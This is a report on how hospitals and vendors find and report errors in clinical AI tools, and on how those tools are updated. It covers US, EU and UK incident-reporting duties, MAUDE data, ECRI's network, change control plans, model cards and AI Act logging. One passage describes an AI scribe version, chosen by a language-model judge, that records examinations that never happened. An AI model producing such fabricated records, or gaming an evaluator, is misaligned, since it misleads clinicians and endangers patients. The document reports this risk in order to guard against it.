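| Manufacturer, US | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked to hear about sooner | FDA | 5 work days |
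| Manufacturer, EU or Great Britain | Serious incident | National regulator | 15 days |
| Manufacturer, EU or Great Britain | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | National regulator | 10 days |
| Manufacturer, EU or Great Britain | Serious threat to public health | National regulator | 2 days |

In the US, a serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A hospital must report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" that the device may have contributed to the harm, even without proof, as CustomsMobile's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* shows for deaths. Mistakes by users count as well as faults in the device.

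According to eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical personnel obtain information about it, and a manufacturer generally does so when any of its employees learns of it. A call to the vendor's helpdesk can therefore start the 30-day reporting period, even if the helpdesk treats the call as a request for training.

Suppose the deterioration score is a medical device, and on Tuesday 3 March 2026 a doctor concludes that its late alarm may have contributed to the patient's transfer to intensive care. The hospital has until 17 March to tell the manufacturer. If it reports on the last day, the manufacturer has until 16 April to tell the FDA. The FDA could first hear of a life-threatening event more than six weeks after the doctor's conclusion, and other hospitals could hear even later.

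US hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules, so they do not have to report malfunctions or near misses that caused no serious injury. Manufacturers have a wider duty to report. If a nurse spots a dangerously wrong insulin dose before giving it, the hospital does not have to report it, but if the hospital tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have to tell the FDA.

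A wrong output from an AI tool is less clearly a malfunction than a broken pump is. A malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or to perform as intended. If the documentation gives a sensitivity of 85%, the tool is expected to miss 15 of every 100 patients with the condition, so the manufacturer can argue that a single miss is normal performance. A hospital has a stronger case if it reports a pattern, such as a sensitivity of 40% among patients whose latest blood test is over six hours old.

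European law deals with this problem more directly. Its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so it covers some near misses. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. When they take action over a safety problem, they must warn users in a field safety notice. The EU's AI Act adds its own incident duties for some high-risk systems.

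Manufacturers will eventually send EU incident reports through EUDAMED, a central database. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study, notes that the database's incident-reporting section was not yet in use. Some EU countries require hospitals to report serious incidents, while others only encourage it. In the UK, health professionals and patients can report device problems, including near misses, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme.

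### Which tools fall outside these duties

The FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Software for purely administrative work, such as predicting missed appointments, is normally not a device. US law also excludes some decision-support software if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. A deterioration score may therefore be a device, depending on what it does and how it presents its results. Software that analyses medical images is usually a device.

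In the US, vendors generally sell scribes as documentation software, not as devices. If such a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient then has a severe reaction, Part 803 may not require anyone to report it, and the vendor could handle it as a customer complaint. NHS England considers scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations likely to be medical devices, so the same error could be a reportable incident in England.

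In April 2026 ECRI warned a congressional subcommittee that reporting is not mandatory for unregulated devices, including many wellness products that measure blood pressure or glucose (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health*). Incorrect readings from a patient's own device can therefore reach a doctor or an AI tool without anyone having a duty to report the error.

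### What the FDA's incident reports contain

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm and 4% near misses. Manufacturers sent 241 of the reports, and hospitals and other user facilities sent only 11.

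Most of these reports had little to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184, and many of the problems were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 25 reports (9%) mainly concerned an algorithm's error. Counting every report about an AI device as an AI error therefore greatly overstates the number of AI errors.

Of the 18 reports of problems with how people used the devices, 10 described harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports on faults in the device itself (13%). Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could have hurt someone, but they may never hear of a mistake in use unless someone is hurt, so these percentages do not show that misuse is four times as dangerous.

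Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE for reports and regulators' websites in 18 European countries for field safety notices.

| Result of the search | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Report or notice found | 77 | 21 (27%) |
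| Neither found | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A report or notice was a useful warning sign, but about half of the recalled devices had none. Some reports may exist under product names that the search missed, and manufacturers may have found some of the faults themselves. Half of all recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, so a hospital that relies on others to find faults could wait more than a year. Problems with use were the most common (12 of the 43 recalled devices), followed by problems with software (11) and incorrect or unexpected output (10).

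Cohen (2025) examined MAUDE data on about 950 AI devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and judged the existing system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. The database can still reveal unexpected faults, but it cannot give an error rate because it doesn't record how often each tool ran and nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

### Why the reports seldom identify the cause

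An error report usually describes what a person saw at the end of a long process. If an image-reading tool misses a tumour, the scan may have been blurred, the software may have selected the wrong images, or the algorithm may have failed on a clear image. Someone who sees only the final output cannot tell which of these happened. In one of the 266 reports, software that estimates blood flow from a CT scan found no serious narrowing of the arteries after a patient's heart attack. The error was discovered because someone repeated the analysis and found a severe narrowing, and the patient needed an emergency procedure.

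Error reports also need the tool's version number. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. Without the version number, an investigator cannot tell whether five similar reports describe one fault or several, or whether an update has already fixed the problem.

The reporter may also have an interest in which cause is named. Five reports in the same set concerned people whose consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed this to user error, because the device detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks. This is fair in a narrow sense, since the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. But one user delayed seeking help because of the result, and a clearer message on the screen might have prevented that. The cause named in a report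 depends on whether the investigator looks only at the algorithm or also at how people understand its output.

The reports are also hard to search and sort. *Current challenges and the way forwards* found that device naming systems have no AI-specific codes, so its researchers had to screen entries by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 552 of the 903 devices were eligible for summary reporting, which lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions instead of reporting each one. These summaries can easily lose the details that would show whether the same inputs led to the same error.

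Even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened without the error. A patient whose alarm came two hours late might have needed intensive care anyway. A hospital shouldn't wait to settle this before reporting, because the duty to report covers events to which the device may have contributed.

### ECRI's reporting network and its work for the FDA

Errors that have no mandatory reporting route can be reported voluntarily to ECRI. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken free, confidential reports about medical devices and technology since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it was extending the network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so a hospital can report a problem with a scribe or chatbot without first working out whether it is legally a device. Scribes were the AI tools that respondents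 to ECRI's survey encountered most often (37%).

ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe a specific hazard exists, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. ECRI can also issue a hazard report to manufacturers, care providers and regulators, which gives a hospital a way to warn others when its vendor does not. But ECRI is not a regulator and cannot order a vendor to hand over its logs, so its investigators depend on what the hospital has saved and what the vendor agrees to share. Reporting to ECRI does not replace any report the law requires.

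Voluntary reports can't show how often a tool fails, but ECRI's other new project may help with that. In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable or contract value, but said the extended reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

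*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an advisory group of US hospitals will take part. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from tools in use and publish the results in evaluation reports and on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028 if the 12 months begin only then. Yesil calls the project a nationwide system that monitors performance in real time. Schabacker's own description is more modest, a framework that hospitals will help to build, and is probably a better guide to what the first contract will deliver.

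The FDA has been preparing for this kind of work and has asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes methods its researchers are developing to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and understand why its performance changes. If the participating hospitals report how many times the tools ran as well as how many errors they made, the ECRI project could produce the error rates that MAUDE cannot. But the contract covers AI-enabled medical devices, so for most scribes, hospitals will still have to rely on their own checks and on voluntary reports.

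## How do error findings lead to a better tool?

In response to an error, a health organisation can change how it uses the tool, and the vendor can change the model. Some models can also update themselves as new data arrive. Each of these changes depends on information from the other party.

| Change | Example | What the hospital needs from the vendor | What the vendor needs from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
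| The hospital changes how it uses the tool | A new alarm threshold, a rule that silences some alarms, staff training | Scores from all runs, and a list of settings it may safely change | Word of the new settings, to make sense of later error reports |
| The vendor changes the model | A new version ignores old blood tests | Advance notice, test results and time to try the new version | Confirmed errors with their inputs, reference answers and outcomes, plus ordinary cases |
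| The model updates itself | A score retrains every month on recent patients | Limits on what can change, the version behind each output, and a way to stop the updates | A steady supply of outcomes and treatments |

The hospital can usually act fastest, as the Bern team did when it stopped sending first-hour alerts to physicians. But changing the threshold only trades missed patients for false alarms, or the reverse. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 1,000 of 10,000 stays and caught 200 of the 500 patients who became critically ill. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 1,500 stays and catch 250 of those patients. The hospital would find 50 more patients but get 450 more false alarms, or nine for each extra patient. It can't calculate this if the vendor supplies only the alarms, because it also needs the scores of patients below the current threshold.

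A new threshold also doesn't change how the tool ranks patients. If an old blood test pushes a sick patient's score below those of healthier patients, the vendor has to change the model.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that self-updating models are harder to regulate because regulators designed approval for a product that stays the same. These models also complicate error analysis, because if each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies diverge and a fault at one hospital may not exist at another. A speaker in AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) therefore suggests asking vendors whether a live tool improves by learning from the hospital's own patients or through a general shared model.

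### One correction from start to finish

In the invented example, the deterioration score raised its alarm late because it relied on a lactate result from the previous afternoon. The vendor proposes version 4.2.2, which ignores lactate results more than six hours old.

The hospital first turns the error into a test case. It stores the inputs exactly as the tool received them at 01:10, including the time of the blood sample, and records that reviewers agreed the tool should have raised an alarm. This case shows only whether a new version fixes that error, so the hospital adds other patients with old results. It also adds a random sample of ordinary stays to check whether the change causes new errors.

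A hospital should give the vendor some of the cases where the tool made errors and keep the rest to test the revised tool. A developer who repeatedly tests a model on the same cases can end up fitting the model to them, even without training on them.

Before anyone tests a change, the vendor should state what it is meant to achieve and what must not get worse. In a hypothetical example from FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer of intensive care monitoring software retrains its model to reduce false alarms. The new version passes only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original version's.

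Both versions then run on the same stored cases, so a difference in their results can't come from one version having sicker patients. Analysts can concentrate on the cases where the two versions disagree.

### When the total improves and one group gets worse

Suppose the test uses the 10,000 stays from the worked example. Both versions raise 800 false alarms, but they miss different patients. Patients on beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, have a smaller rise in heart rate when they deteriorate, so the tool's main warning for them was often a high lactate result from earlier in the day.

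| Critically ill patients | Number | Missed by version 4.2.1 | Missed by version 4.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking beta blockers | 80 | 40 | 52 |
| Not taking beta blockers | 420 | 260 | 198 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 250 |

Total errors fall from 1,100 to 1,050, and overall sensitivity rises from 40% to 50%, but sensitivity among patients on beta blockers falls from 50% to 35%.

To see whether this could be chance, the analysts look at the patients on beta blockers for whom the two versions disagree. The new version catches 3 patients the old one missed, and misses 15 the old one caught. If the versions were equally good for this group, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The finding is weaker if the hospital compared many groups.

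The vendor could solve the problem by letting an old lactate result raise the score but never lower it. Until then, the hospital can stay on the old version. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes an existing method that tests the new model separately in each group and keeps the current model if the new one fails.

A total error count treats all errors as equal. A version of the tool with 100 fewer false alarms and 50 more missed patients would make 50 fewer errors overall, but few doctors would want it.

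### Improvements that disappear on new patients

A new version can look better just because the vendor tried many changes and kept the one with the best score. If a vendor tries ten worthless changes, and each has an even chance of looking slightly better on the test cases, at least one will look better about 999 times in 1,000.

Sunaryono measured how often apparent improvements disappear on separate data, using five collections of real and simulated prediction tasks. A simple rule accepted every change that improved the score on the data used to choose it. On separate data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted changes performed the same as the old model or worse. That share was 38% to 64% among changes that had seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those that had seemed to gain more than two points.

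Sunaryono proposes choosing a change on two-thirds of the data and testing it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds, and accepting the change only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. The result is less certain for medicine, because the 12 clinical tasks came from only six sources. Large vendors may also have far more data than these experiments used, which would make false improvements rarer. Still, a hospital should ask how many versions the vendor tried and whether it used the test cases to choose among them.

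Small losses can also add up over several updates, an effect that Sunaryono calls bio-creep. If each new version is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the last, sensitivity could fall from 85% to 75% in five updates even though every version passed its test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

A vendor may use a language model to judge which version of an AI scribe writes better notes. If the model gives higher scores to notes that sound thorough, the vendor could choose the version that records more examinations that never happened. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes independent clinical evaluation of changes selected this way before they reach patients. The paper cites evidence that judges from different model families make some of the same errors, so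 adding a second judge from another company may not be enough. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from preprints.

### Silent mode, release and the way back

If the new version passes, it runs in silent mode while the old one continues to send the alarms. Silent mode can reveal problems that stored cases can't, such as a live data feed that delivers results too late. Stored cases remain the better test of sensitivity, because only about 42 patients become critically ill each month if the 10,000 stays represent a year.

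On PACS-AI, the open platform for imaging models, every model must pass silent mode before clinicians see its results. Before that stage, Kadoury and colleagues audited the models' files and found faults that no accuracy figure would have revealed. Heart ultrasound software had missing components, and a description named the wrong type of scan.

When a new version is released, the hospital records the date and keeps the old version ready to run. It should also decide beforehand what would make it return to the old version, such as a sudden rise in alarms per ward. For example, if a PACS-AI model crosses a fairness limit, the rule is to retest it in silent mode, then restore the earlier version if the problem persists.

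Going back to an earlier version also means restoring its threshold and silencing rules, because a threshold that suits one version may produce far too many alarms with another. A scribe may be impossible to roll back if the upstream provider has withdrawn the older language model. The hospital then needs another fallback, such as having doctors write the notes themselves.

Someone has to keep doing this for as long as the tool is in use. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees review new tools, but that it is unclear who checks for drift eighteen months later. AI that a supplier switches on inside existing business software may never go before a committee. Dyrda's *'AI is a living organism'* (October 2026) discusses what vendors owe health systems after launch with two chief medical information officers, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health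 and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. The title's comparison is useful because a tool that keeps changing needs a new test after each change. The vendor should therefore keep supplying test versions, results and help with returning to an earlier version.

### Why clinicians' corrections are imperfect training data

Clinicians' corrections can be useful training data, because experts make them during normal work. Kadoury and colleagues log radiologists' changes to the outlines that a model draws, and can use these changes to retrain the model. They consider the changes more informative than a simple "agree" or "disagree". But a vendor can make its model worse if it assumes all such feedback is correct.

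Clinicians accept some wrong outputs. In the invented scribe example, 60 of 200 drafts contained errors and doctors corrected 24. If the vendor treats the other 176 drafts as approved, 36 of them, about one in five, will teach the model to repeat an error. A model that learns from edits by a doctor who likes short notes may also start to leave out facts that the next doctor needs.

Clinicians correct a tool's false alarms more often than its missed cases, because false alarms are easier to notice. A model that learns mainly from dismissed alarms will tend to raise fewer alarms, including fewer correct ones. Complaints could then fall while the tool misses more patients.

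Successful treatment also distorts the training data. If 100 of the 800 apparently false alarms led to treatment that prevented critical illness, and the vendor retrains the model on the recorded outcomes, the model learns to classify these 100 patients as low-risk. The next version may then fail to raise an alarm for similar patients.

The same bias affects the comparison of old and new versions. If only the old version flags a patient and treatment works, the new version looks correct for not flagging that patient. In the beta-blocker example, the new version could therefore be worse than the count of 15 newly missed patients suggests.

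A vendor can reduce these problems by training on a random sample of cases that experts have judged without seeing the tool's output. It can also use outcomes from before launch or from silent mode, when no alarm influenced treatment. For later cases, the vendor needs the hospital's records of what staff did. These precautions matter most for a model that updates itself, because it may learn from feedback that nobody has reviewed.

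### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the US, the manufacturer of an AI medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can make certain changes without a new application. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes, including how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all sites will get the same version
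- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

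A plan might cover retraining on new data, or accepting images from a new model of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. A plan to retrain the deterioration score on new patients might not cover adding a rule that discards old lactate results. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether that rule needs a new application. Plans are therefore better suited to expected improvements than to unforeseen faults, which error analysis often finds.

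The plan should commit the manufacturer to record, and not release, any change that fails its tests. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that this is a recommendation in nonbinding guidance. But if the manufacturer breaks a plan that the FDA has authorised, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

Manufacturers should tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan for changes, and that updates may affect its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes and their tests, without trade secrets.

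Hospitals would also benefit from several measures that the guidance lists only as points for manufacturers to consider. These include letting users read the labelling before an update or opt out of it, setting criteria for going back to the previous version, and rerunning past patients' data on the new model and telling users about clinically meaningful differences. A hospital that wants any of these measures should put it in the contract.

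The rules may change again. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics such as monitoring after launch. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices, but doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by a language model. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

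RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has also finalised principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The EU's AI Act treats changes planned in advance differently from unplanned ones, according to *Update Opacity* (2026).

### The dispute over patients' data

Vendors need customers' cases to find rare faults and to check that a correction works at more than one hospital. A model trained only on data from hospitals willing to share it may work less well for patients at other hospitals.

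Hospitals have good reasons to refuse to share patient data with vendors. Patients gave the information for their own care, every extra copy can leak, and a detailed note may identify the patient even without a name. The hospital may also get nothing in return when the vendor sells the improved model to competing hospitals.

The law firm Morgan Lewis advises parties to consider limiting or banning the vendor's use of patient data to train, benchmark or improve models, except where the contract expressly permits it. The advice also covers de-identified data, prompts, outputs and records of how people use the tool. These limits are sensible, but a ban without exceptions would stop the vendor from keeping the late alarm as a test case. A later version could then reintroduce the fault without anyone noticing before release.

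A hospital can reasonably be more willing to let its records be used to test an AI tool than to train it. Deleting a test case ends its use, but deleting a record after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

| Arrangement | What leaves the hospital | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor may use confirmed errors for testing but not training | A few cases without names, with a deletion date | Too few cases to retrain a model |
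| The hospital runs new versions on its own stored cases | Error counts for each group | The vendor can't see why a case failed |
| A private copy learns only from this hospital's patients | Possibly data, but only for this hospital's copy | Other hospitals don't benefit, and a small one has too few cases |
| Federated learning, in which copies train at several hospitals and the vendor combines the results | Changes to the model's internal numbers | These changes can reveal something about the patients |
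| The vendor gets de-identified data for a stated purpose and period | Records without identifying details | Free text may still identify a patient |

PACS-AI shows that both the images and the models can stay inside the hospital. But each site needs powerful graphics processors, and staff to connect the system to its image archive. A commercial vendor would also have to put its model on the hospital's computers, and might fear that someone will copy it.

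For a small hospital, the best place to start is probably to let the vendor use the errors the hospital has found to test the tool, but not to train it. This requires no new equipment, and the vendor can check every later version against those errors.

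## What does the law require vendors to supply?

None of the main laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom expressly entitles a hospital to a complete event log from an AI vendor. Most rules on healthcare AI cover documentation, and few cover event logs. Vendors must give much of the required information to regulators rather than to the hospitals that use their tools.

### The American model card rule

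For nearly two years, US hospitals have been able to get documentation on some AI tools through the rules for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

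A rule called HTI-1, which ONC (2024) brought into force on 8 February 2024, requires certified software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool that comes with it. ONC calls these facts source attributes, and together they amount to a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had until 31 December 2024 to supply them, in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The attributes include:

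- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it produces, what it is for and which uses are out of scope
- the data on which the developer trained and tested it
- whether it uses particular demographic data
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Developers also have to assess and manage the tools' risks.

HTI-1 defines a predictive tool as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition doesn't depend on how risky the tool is (DLA Piper, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC health IT certification program*, 2023), so it covers a deterioration score whether or not the FDA regulates the score as a device. It less clearly covers a scribe that only drafts notes.

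However, developers have to supply the attributes only for tools they provide as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. The rule doesn't cover an image reader that a hospital buys directly from another company, and in 2025 most hospitals with AI had at least one tool from a third-party developer.

HTI-1 also never required event logs.

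ONC has withdrawn the model card requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deletions: the source attributes, the duty to manage the tools' risks, and the duty to keep both up to date. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) confirms that the AI requirements end on 28 December. A hospital should save copies of its record supplier's model cards before that date, because the supplier may then take them down or stop updating them.

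### The dispute over who reads model cards

ONC proposed the change in December 2025. According to a letter of objection from the California Department of Justice (2026), ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. It also argued that oversight was inconsistent because other healthcare technology companies had no such duty, and that removing the duty would encourage innovation. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC also said it had no evidence that the rule had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to test an algorithm on its own data.

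In the final rule, ONC again noted that clinicians rarely opened the model cards. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show what the model cards cost because it covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

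A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong answer to ONC's first argument. If a committee reads a card and decides not to buy the tool, the card has affected every patient on whom the hospital would have used the tool, even if no doctor read the card.

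California's letter supports this with an inquiry that the state's attorney general began in 2022. Many of the hospitals questioned had relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how the vendors built their models, and said that important information was often "shrouded behind proprietary walls". The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, and their ratings don't show whether they would use the information.

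So neither side had good evidence of how often hospitals used the cards. ONC made its proposal less than a year after developers had to start supplying them, which left little time to collect any. ONC was right that oversight was inconsistent, but extending the duty to other vendors could also have addressed this. California suggested improving the cards if some users found them hard to understand.

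One example in the letter shows what documentation can reveal. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a tool that selected patients for extra support, using the cost of their care as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the tool underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who knew that the tool predicted costs could have asked about this problem before using it. With only an event log, the hospital would have had to find the problem by comparing scores with patients' health after the tool went live.

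### What record software must still log

As proposed, HTI-5 would also have removed the requirements for audit logs. ASTP/ONC's presentation on the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), listed all the privacy and security criteria for removal, including those for recording actions on health information, protecting those records from tampering and producing audit reports. As an alternative, the agency suggested keeping some audit criteria because they help detect fraud. The final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic.

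Certified software must be able to record who opened or changed a chart. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and the vendors that handle their patients' data to record and examine activity in their systems. But neither rule requires a log of what an AI tool received and produced.

HTI-1 also introduced a requirement that certified software let clinicians comment on decision support based on published evidence, such as a reminder from a clinical guideline. The software must also let the hospital export those comments with the user, the date and the action taken. The requirement does not cover predictive models. The deletions that Pennic describes do not concern feedback, so the requirement may well remain. A hospital that uses the export should ask its record supplier whether the export will remain available.

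The rules against information blocking, which limit interference with access to electronic health information, also remain as they were.

### Which decision support escapes the FDA

ONC's argument that the FDA looks after safety holds only for tools that the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

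- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

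The FDA widened this exemption in practice in January 2026, when it revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

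| Tool | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader | Regulated device | It analyses medical images |
| Program that suggests an antibiotic from the chart and a guideline, and shows its reasons | Exempt | A doctor can check the reasons |
| Score that warns of deterioration within hours | Often a device | Staff may have too little time to check its reasoning |
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Usually sold as a non-device | It documents care and does not recommend any |

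It is unclear whether deterioration scores count as medical devices, and Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside record software fall outside FDA review. A hospital should ask the vendor in writing whether its tool is a device and, if not, which exemption applies.

The fourth condition of the exemption is that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. The guidance recommends that vendors explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. A vendor that relies on the exemption should already have this explanation, so the hospital can ask for it. The condition is hard to reconcile with ONC's case for dropping model cards, because ONC doubts that clinicians have time to read about how a tool works.

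Manufacturers of regulated devices must supply labelling, including instructions for use. The FDA publishes summaries of many of its decisions on these devices and can inspect manufacturers and their records, but no general FDA rule requires a manufacturer to give each hospital a log of the tool's runs. Manufacturers must investigate serious incidents but need not send the hospital their findings. Notice of changes made under a predetermined change control plan is largely recommended rather than required.

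### American duties that fall on the hospital

The federal nondiscrimination rule, to which ONC pointed, places its duty on health organisations instead of vendors. Since May 2025, organisations that receive federal funds have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Some of the source attributes showed directly whether a tool used these characteristics. From 28 December, record suppliers will no longer have to provide that information, but hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find it.

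State laws rarely fill the gap. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary can help a hospital choose a scribe, but it doesn't show how often the scribe makes mistakes. Another California law, AB 3030, concerns what health organisations tell patients about messages written by generative AI. States can also act against vendors that give false information. California's letter mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a developer accused of making false claims about its healthcare AI. Such action may discourage vendors from exaggerating their tools' accuracy, but it doesn't oblige them to disclose anything.

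### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws that requires AI tools to keep event logs, and the duty applies only to high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. European device rules require this for most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients, so image readers and deterioration scores will usually be covered. The Act separately lists systems for prioritising patients in emergency care as high-risk. Scribes that only write up consultations and programs that predict missed appointments are normally not high-risk.

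The Act calls the company that develops a tool the provider. This is usually the vendor, and the hospital is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | The tool can automatically record events throughout its life | Event logs |
| 13 | Vendor | Instructions for the hospital on purpose, accuracy, known risks, planned changes and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs | Documentation |
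| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Event logs |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitor the tool, report risks and serious incidents to the vendor and authorities, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months | Event logs and error reports |
| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life | Monitoring |
| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Error reports |

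Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a medical tool's logs to cover events that help to identify risks and major changes, to monitor the tool after sale and to supervise its use. It does not specify which fields the tool must log. The Act gives a minimum list of entries only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A vendor could therefore argue that logging only alarms and technical faults is enough, unless the contract names the fields.

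A second weakness is that the hospital may not be able to get the logs. Each party keeps the logs under its own control, so if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may keep all of them. Authorities can demand those logs under Article 21, but the Act gives the hospital no equivalent right. The hospital can reasonably argue that it needs the logs to monitor the tool properly, and that instructions on collecting them make sense only if it can obtain them, but a contract clause giving it access is much safer.

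Six months is also a short retention period for medicine. Suppose that in September 2028 a tool raises an alarm too late, and the patient's family complains in May 2029. The vendor may have lawfully deleted the log in March. By contrast, the vendor must keep its technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after it puts the tool on the market. If the log is gone, an investigator could still find out how the vendor designed the tool, but not what the tool did for the patient.

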